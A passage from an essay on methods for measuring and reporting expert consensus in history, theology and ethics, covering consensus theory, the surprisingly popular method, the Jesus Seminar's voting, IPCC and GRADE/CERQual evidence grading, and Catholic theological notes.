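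The theory then estimates the answers by giving more weight to more competent people. A vote from someone with competence *D* multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*), which is 4 for Anna, about 5.7 for Ben and 9 for Clara. If the odds start even, and Anna and Ben say yes while Clara says no, the final odds are about 2.5 to 1 for yes, so Clara is narrowly outvoted even though she is the most competent of the three.

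All this assumes that everyone's responses reflect one shared set of answers. A panel of three is too small to test that assumption, because three competences can fit almost any three rates of agreement. A panel of 20 has 190 pairs, and 20 competences will reproduce all 190 rates only if the assumption is roughly true. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds the strongest pattern in the table of agreement rates and then the next strongest. By convention, the panel passes if the first pattern is at least three times as strong as the second and nobody's estimated competence is negative.

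A panel split evenly between two schools of thought would fail. If members agree 90% of the time within their school and 50% across schools, the two patterns are equally strong. If they agree only 10% of the time across schools, one pattern explains everything, but half the panel gets a negative competence score.

The main objection is that the theory measures conformity. Anna, Ben and Clara would have agreed at the same rates if their competences were −0.6, −0.7 and −0.8, meaning that something reliably misled all three. The theory assumes that the competences are positive. A school of thought whose members share an error can therefore pass the test easily, and a lone dissenter who is right will get the lowest competence score on the panel.

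In the theory's original use, this hardly matters. An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may want to know what the village believes, and someone who shares the village's beliefs knows that. The theory could likewise help identify which views a field holds and who represents them best, but it can't turn the result into evidence about Paul.

Scholarly opinions break another of its assumptions, that being wrong on one question doesn't make a person more likely to be wrong on the next. Ephesians and Colossians share a good deal of wording, so a scholar who is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the other.

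### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Another method tries to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and even those who said no expected to be outvoted. The average predicted vote for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method correctly chose "no".

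Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model in which voters who reason perfectly answer two questions, the one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The average predictions in the table follow from the model's numbers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
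| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so no rule that uses only those could get both questions right.

In tests with real people, the method also made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. With the artworks, it helped by correcting a bias towards low prices. Expensive works are rare, so people who are unsure guess low, and a majority vote counts that same background knowledge once for every such guess. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professionals got it right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly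 popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. On general knowledge it reduced errors by only 14%, partly because most predictions of how others would vote were close to an even split and so rarely overturned the majority.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for historical and legal disputes, since it doesn't require a verifiable answer. But they tested it only on questions whose answers could be checked. They also promise only the best answer given the panel's evidence, and that answer could still be wrong.

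The method may sometimes work for historical questions. Suppose most papyrologists accept a letter as ancient, but a few have seen an unpublished laboratory report that the ink is modern. Those few will say the letter is a forgery and expect to be outvoted. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes this situation, in which some evidence is widely known and the rest is "concentrated in small groups".

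Philosophers' evidence is mostly public. A moral anti-realist has usually read the same arguments as a realist and weighs them differently, so the minority usually has no extra fact, such as Harrisburg being the capital of Pennsylvania. The method also assumes that an answer would get more votes if it were true than if it were false, and that people know roughly how the vote would split in each case. An opponent of moral realism might say that philosophers believe it because of their upbringing and training, which would have been the same whether or not it was true. And nobody has experience of how a profession votes in a world without moral facts.

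Philosophers also mispredict their colleagues for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge, such as what the journals publish. On Newcomb's problem, the Metasurvey's average forecast for taking two boxes was only 0.4 points too high, but the method would select one box as the answer because of that gap, which is a poor reason to change one's mind.

### The Jesus Seminar's coloured beads

In 1985 the New Testament scholar Robert Funk convened the Jesus Seminar, a panel that voted on what Jesus actually said. Westar Institute, which ran the panel, reports in *The Jesus Seminar* that 30 scholars attended the first meeting and more than 200 joined at some stage. They met twice a year to debate papers circulated in advance, and voted at the end of each debate. According to Westar Institute's *Jesus Seminar Phase 1 Sayings of Jesus*, they sorted more than 1,500 versions of about 500 items, from every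 surviving gospel and report of the first three centuries. The results appeared in 1993 as *The Five Gospels*, which prints Jesus's words in four colours. The fifth gospel is Thomas, an early collection of sayings that is not in the Bible.

Each scholar voted by dropping a coloured bead into a box. The organisers averaged the scores and divided by three, which gave a number between 0 and 1. Christianity Today's *Five Gospels No Christ*, a hostile review, gives the scores and cut-offs:

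| Bead | Meaning | Score | Average needed to print a saying in this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Jesus said this or something very like it | 3 | 0.7501 or more |
| Pink | Jesus probably said something like it | 2 | 0.5001 to 0.7500 |
| Grey | Jesus did not say it, but it may reflect his ideas | 1 | 0.2501 to 0.5000 |
| Black | Jesus did not say it, and it comes from someone else | 0 | 0.2500 or less |

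Ballots that Mahlon Smith published in *Red Letter Edition* fit these cut-offs. The next table shows three of them, in percentages, below three invented ballots.

| Ballot | Red | Pink | Grey | Black | Average | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: split between red and black | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | Grey |
| Invented: split between pink and grey | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | Grey |
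| Invented: three to one for pink over black | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0.50 | Grey |
| Luke 12:2, on secrets coming to light | 0 | 70 | 26 | 4 | 0.55 | Pink |
| Matthew 10:29–31, on God and sparrows | 25 | 36 | 21 | 18 | 0.56 | Pink |
| Thomas 5:2, on secrets coming to light | 0 | 59 | 24 | 18 | 0.47 | Grey |

The first two panels get the same average and the same colour. In the first, half the members are sure that Jesus said the words and half are sure that he didn't. In the second, everybody is near the middle. A reader who sees grey can't tell which panel produced it, even though nobody in the first panel voted grey. The real ballots on Luke 12:2 and Matthew 10:29–31 have a milder version of this problem. Their averages are almost equal, but a quarter of the voters chose red for Matthew's saying about sparrows and nobody did for Luke's saying about secrets.

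N. T. Wright (1999) made this objection in *Five Gospels but No Gospel*, and was baffled by the vote on the parable of the two sons. 58% of the scholars chose red or pink, yet the book prints the parable in grey. Wright thought that a voting system with such results "ought to be scrapped". This can happen because the border between pink and grey is an average score of 1.5. A pink vote is half a point above that and a black vote is one and a half points below, so one black vote cancels three pink ones. Even a majority of 75% can end up in grey, as in the third invented ballot.

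Robert Miller (1996), who had belonged to the Seminar for ten years, replied that this happened to only 15 of 518 sayings. He defended the average because it gives weight to everyone's vote, and said it was better than any other system the members knew. But the median vote would have avoided the anomaly. If the votes are ordered from red to black, the median is the middle one, so it is red or pink whenever a majority chose those colours.

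Miller's better defence is that the Seminar published the percentages for every item. Critics found the anomalies by looking up these percentages, and anyone can use them to recalculate the results by another rule. The colours still mislead readers who look only at them, probably including most people who bought the book for its colours.

The meaning of grey was also unclear. Officially it could mean that Jesus didn't say the words but that they are based on his ideas, or that their content might tell us something about him. Unofficially, according to Robert Miller, it meant "Well, maybe". Wright reports that members sometimes regarded grey as a victory. For example, a paper in favour of Luke 19:42–44, a warning that Jerusalem will be destroyed, got the saying a grey rating when nearly all similar sayings were rated black. A reader would take that grey to mean "probably not".

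The grey category also affects the Seminar's most quoted result, that Jesus did not say 82% of the words attributed to him. The other 18% are the red and pink sayings, and that percentage is lower because the total includes gospels that the Seminar unanimously voted black from beginning to end. Miller, like many members, also used some grey sayings as evidence about Jesus. He guessed that most members considered around 50% of Matthew, Mark, Luke and Thomas usable as evidence.

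### Who voted, and what they could claim

Critics objected to the panel as well as the arithmetic. *The Five Gospels* lists 74 scholars. Wright acknowledged that several were distinguished but noted that none taught at Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Duke, McGill or Stanford, and that E. P. Sanders, one of the most influential scholars of Jesus, was absent. Christianity Today added that 75 conservative scholars with the same beads would have produced radically different results. That is surely right, and the same criticism applies to any panel whose members choose to join.

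Miller replied that the Seminar was open to anyone with the right academic credentials. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Why the Ugly Attacks?* adds, in the Seminar's defence, that a group which accepts every qualified applicant can't control who joins. Open membership answers the charge that Funk picked a friendly jury, but it doesn't make the panel representative, because scholars who disliked the project could stay away. Miller also pointed out that he taught introductory courses at an obscure college, which made him more typical of biblical scholars than a professor at Harvard. He has a point, but scholars with typical jobs can still hold untypical opinions.

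Miller's own account contains the best evidence of a selection effect. Scholars most disputed the Seminar's finding that Jesus was not apocalyptic, meaning that he did not preach that God was about to end the present age. Most members who thought he was apocalyptic eventually left. Later votes therefore came from a panel with fewer dissenters, and would have moved towards the majority even if nobody had changed their mind.

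There were also far fewer voters than members. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that nearly two dozen scholars voted at one session, and Smith's percentages suggest similar numbers. Those for Thomas 5:2 exactly match a split of ten pink, four grey and three black among 17 voters. If that was the vote, one scholar switching from black to pink would have changed the printed colour.

Wright thought the members had decided in advance what Jesus was like and then rejected the sayings that didn't fit. But Miller joined with the usual assumption that Jesus was apocalyptic, and the papers and debates persuaded him, one saying at a time, to vote grey or black. Nobody can check how many others changed their minds, since the members voted in secret and only after the debate. If they had also voted beforehand, as in the IDEA protocol, the two ballots would show how many members the debates persuaded.

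Others ridiculed the idea of voting on history. One critic wrote that the Jesus Seminar offered mere opinions and coloured marbles. *Alchemy and Accuracy* (Beliefnet, 2000) replied that papers had preceded every vote. *Jesus in Four Colors* (Biblical Archaeology Society) concedes that a vote can't settle a historical question, but defends voting as a way to measure how far scholars agree. That is a reasonable aim, as long as whoever reports the result says which scholars voted.

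Miller looked in *The Five Gospels* for a claim that the Seminar spoke for scholars in general, and found none about its specific results. He admitted, though, that the book implies most scholars no longer think Jesus expected the end of the age, and he doubted that this was accurate. He thought the Seminar represented a consensus only on basic points, such as that Jesus did not say everything the gospels attribute to him. Richard Hays, a critic, had written that most professional biblical scholars were deeply sceptical of the Seminar's methods and conclusions. Miller asked how Hays knew this, and suggested that the Society of Biblical Literature poll its members.

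Miller would not have been entirely satisfied even with a poll, because he doubted that many scholars with opinions about the Gospel of Peter, a disputed early text, had spent 20 hours studying it in Greek. A panel that reads and debates papers before it votes has an advantage over a questionnaire in this respect.

### A statement with 29 signatures

Experts can also sign and publish a joint statement. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and others did this in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Their paper, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), concerns a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised in 1984. The repugnant conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being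 equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

A theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing implies the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 100 have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of two trillion, so the theory ranks the second population as better. The signatories agree that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be acceptable, though many philosophers have taken this implication as enough to refute a theory. They agree on little else about the conclusion. Some think it is true, some are unsure but wouldn't mind much if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

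A statement, unlike a ballot with beads, shows readers exactly what each person endorsed. Specialists can adjust the wording until it says what they mean, which avoids the problem with short survey labels. Readers can also look up what the signatories have written elsewhere. Torbjörn Tännsjö's signature, for example, is unsurprising because he had already argued for accepting the repugnant conclusion. A signature from someone who finds the conclusion absurd would be more informative, since the statement makes theories that person rejects easier to defend.

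Readers can't tell how many people declined to sign the statement by Zuber and colleagues, and the same is true of the letter against the genocide scholars' resolution. Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that avoids the conclusion, and philosophers who share his aim had good reason not to sign. The list of signatories doesn't show whether these philosophers are a small minority of the field or most of it. The Seminar's ballots had faults, but they did record the votes against.

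The 29 are also not fully independent. At least five of them, Nick Beckstead, Alexander Berger, Michelle Hutchinson, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, have worked for organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. They may have heard the same arguments from the same people. Signatures also don't show how confident each person was, or whether they had the same reasons.

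A writer could fairly report that "29 researchers, who disagree about whether the repugnant conclusion is true, agree that a theory shouldn't be rejected just for implying it." Reporting that "most population ethicists agree" would require sending the claim to everyone who has published on the subject and counting the refusals too.

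## Grading the evidence separately from the agreement

Votes, surveys and joint statements show how many experts hold a view, but not how much evidence they have for it. Climate scientists grade evidence and agreement separately, while medical researchers grade only the evidence. Both groups use words where a number would be too precise, so historians, theologians and ethicists could borrow parts of their systems.

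### The climate panel's grid

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises research for governments. Under the guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010, chapter teams separately rate the evidence for each main finding and the level of agreement on it. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. They rate agreement across the field, not just within the team, as low, medium or high. The guidance doesn't attach percentages to these words, so "high agreement" could mean that 80% of a field agrees or that 99% does.

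The two ratings determine what else the authors can report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

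Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with the ratings for evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination of ratings. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact, without a confidence label. By the same rule, a historian would write that Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 without adding "very high confidence".

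A separate likelihood scale puts probabilities into words. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes. To use the scale, authors need an actual probability from statistics, models or expert elicitation, and their confidence should be high or very high. If a panel of scholars gave Paul a 30% chance of having written Ephesians, they should also have that level of confidence before using the scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues also say that "about as likely as not" should not express a lack of knowledge, so someone who knows nothing about an ancient letter shouldn't use the term for the chance that it is genuine.

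Since the ratings are judgements, each key finding needs a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains its ratings. The account describes the evidence and the agreement, and may also state the assumptions behind the finding and how the authors reconciled conflicting results. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. On interpretive questions, the traceable account may be the most useful part of the system, because a reader who thinks the authors trusted one text too much can see where they did so and work out how the rating would change.

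The panel's fourth assessment, published in 2007, was less uniform. Its confidence levels stood for numerical chances of being correct, with "very high" meaning at least nine in ten. Working Group III used neither confidence nor likelihood, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, and reported only the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. This group assesses policies and technologies for limiting climate change, and is the closest of the panel's three groups to social science. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* quotes the group's finding of "high agreement and much evidence" that, given the right incentives, existing and expected technologies could achieve every stabilisation level the group assessed.

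In 2010, an outside review recommended that all three groups use ratings of this kind. It also advised against using confidence levels to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The panel then removed the numbers from its confidence scale.

### What confidence has to do with probability

Removing the numbers made some statements hard to interpret, because authors often use both scales in one sentence. In the fifth assessment, they judged it likely, with high confidence, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and very unlikely, with medium confidence, that it would warm the Earth by more than 6°C. But if the first range has at least a 66% chance, warming above 6°C has at most a 34% chance, and that conclusion should carry the same high confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the authors had high or medium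 confidence about values above 6°C.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend their earlier proposal, which would solve this. In their view, confidence applies to the statement about probability and not directly to the temperature. Assessors could have high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below a third, but only medium confidence that it is below a tenth, because a vaguer statement needs less evidence. In one version, assessors would start with the probability estimates they found most plausible and report the range these cover. Including less plausible estimates would widen the range and raise their confidence in it.

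*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the panel couldn't do this in practice. For most quantities, nobody has worked out the full set of estimates that fit the evidence, and there is no principled way to rank them. Bradley and colleagues reply that their proposal never depended on that procedure, although the panel's sixth assessment did use a version of it. They also defend trading precision for confidence. The same trade-off is familiar in other fields. For example, a scholar can be more confident that Ephesians dates from the first century than that it dates from the 80s.

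The meaning of "likely" is also in doubt. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel combines two types of statistics. Classical methods measure how often a procedure would give the right answer if repeated many times, while Bayesian methods use data to update an initial assumption about what is probable. For human-caused warming by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a range of 0.89–1.17°C and a classical one gave 0.92–1.30°C. The panel gave a "likely" range of 0.8–1.3°C, the narrowest in tenths of a degree that covered these and a third study. Dethier concludes that "likely" means only that a hypothesis scored well by some suitable method. This lets the panel compare different types of study, but makes it harder to know what the result means in practice.

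The philosopher Wayne Myrvold sees behind the two scales a useful distinction between how strongly someone should believe a claim and how well founded that degree of belief is. For example, a person might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed 10,000 times and to one they have just picked up. The first estimate has far better support, and another ten tosses would hardly change it.

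Authors have also found the system hard to use. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* cites criticism that the system was applied inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales were unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint from January 2026, still calls it challenging to apply.

A writer can avoid most of these problems by giving only the two ratings, for evidence and agreement, as Working Group III did. This also helps on interpretive questions, where a confidence level can count the same evidence twice if scholars agree because they share it.

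### The baptism of Jesus and the causes of the First World War

Two historical questions illustrate the grid. The first is whether John the Baptist baptised Jesus. He does in the Gospels of Mark and Matthew, though in Matthew he first objects that Jesus should baptise him instead. Luke mentions the baptism without saying who performed it. In the Gospel of John, the Baptist describes the Spirit descending on Jesus, but there is no baptism. The Jewish historian Josephus, writing in the 90s, confirms that John baptised people but does not mention Jesus among them.

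That is little evidence, and it is even less on the usual view that Matthew and Luke both copied from Mark. The main argument for the baptism is that Christians would hardly have invented it. They believed that Jesus was sinless and greater than John, so a story in which John baptised him for the forgiveness of sins was awkward, and John's objection in Matthew looks like an attempt to explain it. A sceptic can answer that Mark shows no sign of embarrassment, and that a scene in which a voice from heaven calls Jesus its son was useful to Christians. "Limited" is a fair rating for this evidence.

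Agreement that Jesus was baptized is high. In *Jesus Remembered*, James Dunn names the baptism and the crucifixion as the two facts about Jesus's life that almost everyone accepts. This is his impression, so a traceable account should name him. It should also state that the rating covers only the baptism, not whether the heavens opened, on which scholars agree much less.

The second question is what caused the First World War. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Historians have an enormous amount of evidence about those weeks and the years before them, including telegrams, military plans, diaries and memoirs. Germany's published collection of diplomatic papers alone runs to 40 volumes. There are gaps, such as the missing full record of the French president's talks with the tsar that July,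 but few events of the period left more documents.

Historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders knowingly risked a general war to make their country a world power. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across several governments, and Sean McMeekin puts more of it on Russia. Other historians emphasise alliances, arms races or nationalism over the choices of any one government.

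"The causes of the First World War" is a topic, so it can't be rated until someone turns it into specific claims. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise making a finding general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that it loses its meaning. The table shows ratings for two claims about the war alongside the baptism. These ratings are only illustrations, and specialists might dispute them.

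| Finding | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| John baptised Jesus | Limited | High |
| Germany promised in early July 1914 to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia | Robust | High |
| Germany's leaders were mainly responsible for the war | Medium | Low |

The last rating depends on which edition of the panel's rules a historian follows. The fourth assessment's scale measured only the amount of evidence, so this claim would have got the top label, "much evidence". The 2010 guidance added consistency as a criterion. Historians use the same documents to support rival accounts, which is a reason to choose "medium", but someone who thought the documents clearly favoured Fischer could argue for "robust".

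None of the three findings would get a confidence level under the panel's rule for matters that nobody can measure. A historian might want an exception for the baptism, because it either happened or didn't. The historian would then need to explain how much of the confidence came from the texts and how much from colleagues' agreement.

A writer limited to one word might call both the baptism and Germany's responsibility "uncertain". Readers would probably conclude that scholars are divided over the baptism, which they aren't, or that the records of 1914 are missing, when historians have more than any one person could read. The same word would also fit the meaning of the signs on the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete that nobody has convincingly deciphered. In that case the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Some readers would also take "uncertain" to mean "probably false",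 since people understand such words differently.

The single word also leaves out what could change experts' minds. A newly discovered early text about John might matter a lot for the question of the baptism. Another thousand telegrams probably wouldn't settle who was mainly responsible for the war, because historians also disagree about what responsibility means. They may differ, for example, on whether a government that encourages its ally to attack is more to blame than one that mobilises its army early.

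### Grading evidence in medicine

Medical researchers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they can be about a treatment's effect: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, involve different patients or treatments from the ones in question, or leave a wide margin of error. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the grade of observational studies, for example if the effect is very large. Doctors' opinions of the treatment play no part, so GRADE has no equivalent of the climate panel's agreement rating.

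Some health research, such as interviews with parents about why they hesitate to vaccinate a child, produces no effect to estimate. GRADE-CERQual adapts the GRADE system to findings that reviewers draw from several such qualitative studies. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018) defines four components, which the table restates as questions.

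| Component | Question |
|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Were there problems in how researchers designed or carried out the studies? |
| Coherence | Does the finding clearly fit the data in the studies? |
| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough to support the finding? |
| Relevance | Do the studies cover the people, places and topic that the review is about? |

In a second paper with the same title, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to combine the answers. Every finding starts at high confidence. Reviewers then rate their concerns about each component as none or very minor, minor, moderate, or serious. A serious concern normally lowers confidence in the finding by at least one level, and several smaller ones may do the same. High confidence means the finding is highly likely to reasonably represent what it describes. Moderate means this is likely, low means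 it is possible, and very low means it is unclear.

In one review of the mistreatment of women in childbirth, the finding that health workers had used physical force got high confidence because it came from 15 studies in ten countries, even though the studies had moderate limitations. The finding that they had used bed restraints and mouth gags got very low confidence because it came from two studies with thin data. Lewin and colleagues caution that thin data don't show that a practice is rare. They also advise against adding up scores, which would make the judgement look more precise than it is. They ask reviewers to explain each rating in a table, which serves much the same purpose as the climate panel's traceable account.

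Some of CERQual's developers have checked how faithfully reviewers use it. In a search in August 2020, they found 233 reviews that applied the four components, and judged that 97 of them (42%) had seriously misused the method. The most common serious error, in 43 reviews, was applying it to findings that mixed qualitative and quantitative data. Other reviewers mistook it for a way to judge individual studies or the review as a whole. The developers had concerns about all but 11 of the remaining 136 reviews, although many of these concerns were minor.

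Some reviewers gave a finding high confidence simply because a certain number of studies supported it. It would be the same mistake to call a historical claim well supported because forty books repeat it. These results suggest that historians who adopted such a system would need training and worked examples as well as a list of components.

### When the finding is an interpretation

Most reviewers have used CERQual for findings that describe what people said or did, but findings in the humanities are more often explanations. Cooper, Leon and colleagues (*Applying GRADE-CERQual to Interpretive Review Findings*, 2024) tried CERQual on both types of finding in a review of why parents accept or refuse childhood vaccines.

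A complex explanation makes more claims than a description, so it needs more evidence to get the same confidence grade. One descriptive finding was that travel, childcare and work make it hard for some poorer parents to get their children vaccinated. It got high confidence, although it rested on six studies with fairly thin data. One interpretive finding was that many parents, mostly in wealthy countries, follow a "neoliberal logic" in which health is a matter of individual choice and responsibility, and that this leads some of them to resist vaccination messages. Fifteen studies with rich data supported that finding, but it got only moderate confidence.

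Coherence was difficult to judge, though the method didn't fail outright. The parents had talked about choice, risk and responsibility. None had mentioned neoliberalism, which the reviewers inferred. Any such inference goes beyond the data, so a strict reviewer would give every interpretation a low grade. Cooper and colleagues considered starting interpretive findings at a lower level and letting good evidence raise them, but they couldn't say how interpretive a finding had to be to start lower.

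Cooper and colleagues also had to decide how to treat rival interpretations, since psychological theories of how people weigh risks could explain the same interviews. They counted a rival against their finding only if it contradicted the finding, and they found none that did. This is a reasonable way to grade the claim that a neoliberal outlook plays some part in parents' refusal. It would be too lenient for the claim that this outlook is the main reason, because a compatible rival could be the more important cause. Historians of 1914 face the same problem, since German ambition and the alliance system could both have contributed to the war.

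Wording affected the grades too. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, "many parents, particularly in high-income countries, prefer homeopathy" might get high confidence, while the same sentence without the phrase about high-income countries would get moderate or low. A grade for an interpretive claim is therefore useful only alongside the claim's exact wording.

### What carries over to history, theology and ethics

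All four components have a counterpart in history, though some work less well in theology and ethics.

| Component | History | Theology | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Carries over as source criticism | Carries over for claims about texts | Factual premises only |
| Coherence | Carries over | Carries over within a stated tradition | Partly, as consistency between principles and judgements |
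| Adequacy | Carries over with a check for copying | Carries over for claims about texts | Factual premises only |
| Relevance | Carries over | Depends on which sources a tradition accepts | Factual premises only |

Historians already assess methodological limitations in their own way, by asking whether a source is genuine, how close its author was to the events, and what the author had to gain. A reviewer could ask similar questions about modern historians, such as whether they had read the Russian archives. Relevance matters when a historian uses a third-century law code to reconstruct life in the first century. Adequacy needs an extra check for independence, because the gospels of Matthew and Mark may be two versions of one source, whereas two interview studies normally have different participants. The climate panel's grid already includes such a check, because evidence must come from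 independent lines to count as robust.

CERQual's starting point of high confidence doesn't suit theories. It makes sense for a finding that reviewers have just drawn from several studies, but anyone can propose a theory about the First World War. If Fischer's and McMeekin's accounts both started at high confidence, a reader would begin by trusting two claims that conflict.

Theological claims about what a text says or when it was written can be graded on the same scale as historical claims. Claims about doctrine are harder to grade, because traditions disagree about what counts as evidence. A decree of the Council of Trent carries great weight for Catholics and little for Baptists. Catholic theologians have their own scale for the certainty of doctrines, but it assumes the Church's authority.

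Mastrandrea and colleagues ask the climate panel's authors to rate a conditional finding separately from the conditions it depends on, and the same approach could help here. For example, the conclusion that Paul wrote Ephesians follows easily from the premise that the Bible contains no errors, because the letter names him as its author. A writer can report that this inference is strong and that biblical scholars disagree about the premise, and scholars on both sides could accept that report.

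Evidence is hard to grade in ethics mainly because an argument has no body of studies to rate. One argument holds that it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms because the animals suffer greatly, buyers help to cause that suffering, and it is wrong to help cause great suffering for a minor benefit. Biologists can study the first premise and economists the second, so both could have an evidence grade, but the third could not. Twenty articles in favour of the third premise can't be counted like twenty clinical trials, because they may all give the same argument and one good objection could defeat them all. A writer can report the best arguments for and against the premise, and how many ethicists accept it, but should not call the evidence for it limited or robust.

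Some ethicists treat intuitions about cases as evidence. A reviewer could check whether an intuition stays the same when the order or wording of the cases changes, and whether people in different cultures share it. The results would be worth reporting, but philosophers disagree about whether to rely on intuitions at all, so a grade based on these checks would mean little to many of the experts it was supposed to inform.

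## Grades of certainty in theology, textual criticism and art history

Interpretive fields have their own scales, some much older than those of climate science and medicine. Catholic theologians grade doctrines, and Muslim jurists determine which rulings everyone accepts. Editors of the New Testament grade their choices between manuscripts, and a team of art historians sorted Rembrandt's paintings into three classes. The art historians eventually abandoned this classification, and the New Testament's current editors have doubts about their grades.

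### Catholic theological notes

A theological note is a short label that describes how a doctrine relates to divine revelation and to the Church's teaching authority, and often how certain it is (Schrader 2025, *Theological Notes and Censures*). Before the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, most Catholic theology textbooks gave a note to every thesis.

Ludwig Ott's textbook *Fundamentals of Catholic Dogma*, excerpted in The Evangelization Station's *The Theological Grades of Certainty*, gives a well-known set of notes. The table lists the grades from highest to lowest. Most of the examples are Ott's own verdicts on claims about Mary, the mother of Jesus.

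| Note | Meaning | Example | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogma | The Church teaches that God revealed it | God took Mary, body and soul, into heaven | Authority |
| Church doctrine | The Church has finally ruled on it, though God did not reveal it directly | A particular pope held office legitimately | Authority |
| Close to faith | Theologians generally think God revealed it, but the Church has not finally said so | Mary never sinned | Agreement |
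| Theologically certain | It is bound up with revealed doctrine, but the Church has not finally ruled on it | By giving birth to Jesus, Mary became the channel of all grace | Argument |
| Common teaching | Theologians are free to differ but generally accept it | Mary never felt sinful desire | Agreement |
| Probable | It has reasonable support | Since Mary entered heaven, nobody has received grace without her help | Argument |
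| Tolerated opinion | It has weak support, but the Church allows it | | Permission |

The last column, which isn't Ott's, shows that his grades don't all measure the same thing. A doctrine that every theologian accepts can rank below one that a few have deduced from revelation. "Theologically certain" also means something narrower than it seems to, because even a sound deduction gives anyone who doubts the revealed premise no reason to accept the conclusion.

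A claim can also reach the highest grade without new evidence. In 1946 Pope Pius XII asked the world's bishops whether he should define Mary's assumption into heaven as a dogma. Nearly all said yes, and he did so in 1950, although nobody had found a new document about the end of Mary's life. According to a table by Cartechini and Daly, based on a 1951 handbook for Vatican officials, a Catholic who denies a dogma commits heresy and a mortal sin. Catholic theologians' agreement on the assumption since 1950 is therefore weak evidence for it, like agreement among the staff of a college that dismisses dissenters.

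The notes for agreement, like Bart Ehrman's phrase "most critical scholars", usually rest on one person's impression rather than a count. For example, Ott labels the view that Mary died before her assumption "more common" without saying how much more common it is. But he follows his notes with arguments from scripture and early Christian writers, which readers can judge for themselves.

### Consensus in Islamic law

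Sunni jurists traditionally derive law from the Qur'an, the Prophet Muhammad's example, analogy and consensus (*ijma*). Consensus has this role because of a saying attributed to Muhammad that his community will never agree on an error. Ibn Taymiyyah, in *Ijmaa' (Scholarly Consensus)*, accepts that principle, although he spent much of his career disputing other jurists' claims of consensus. For these jurists a true consensus settles a question, so they argued at length about what counts as one.

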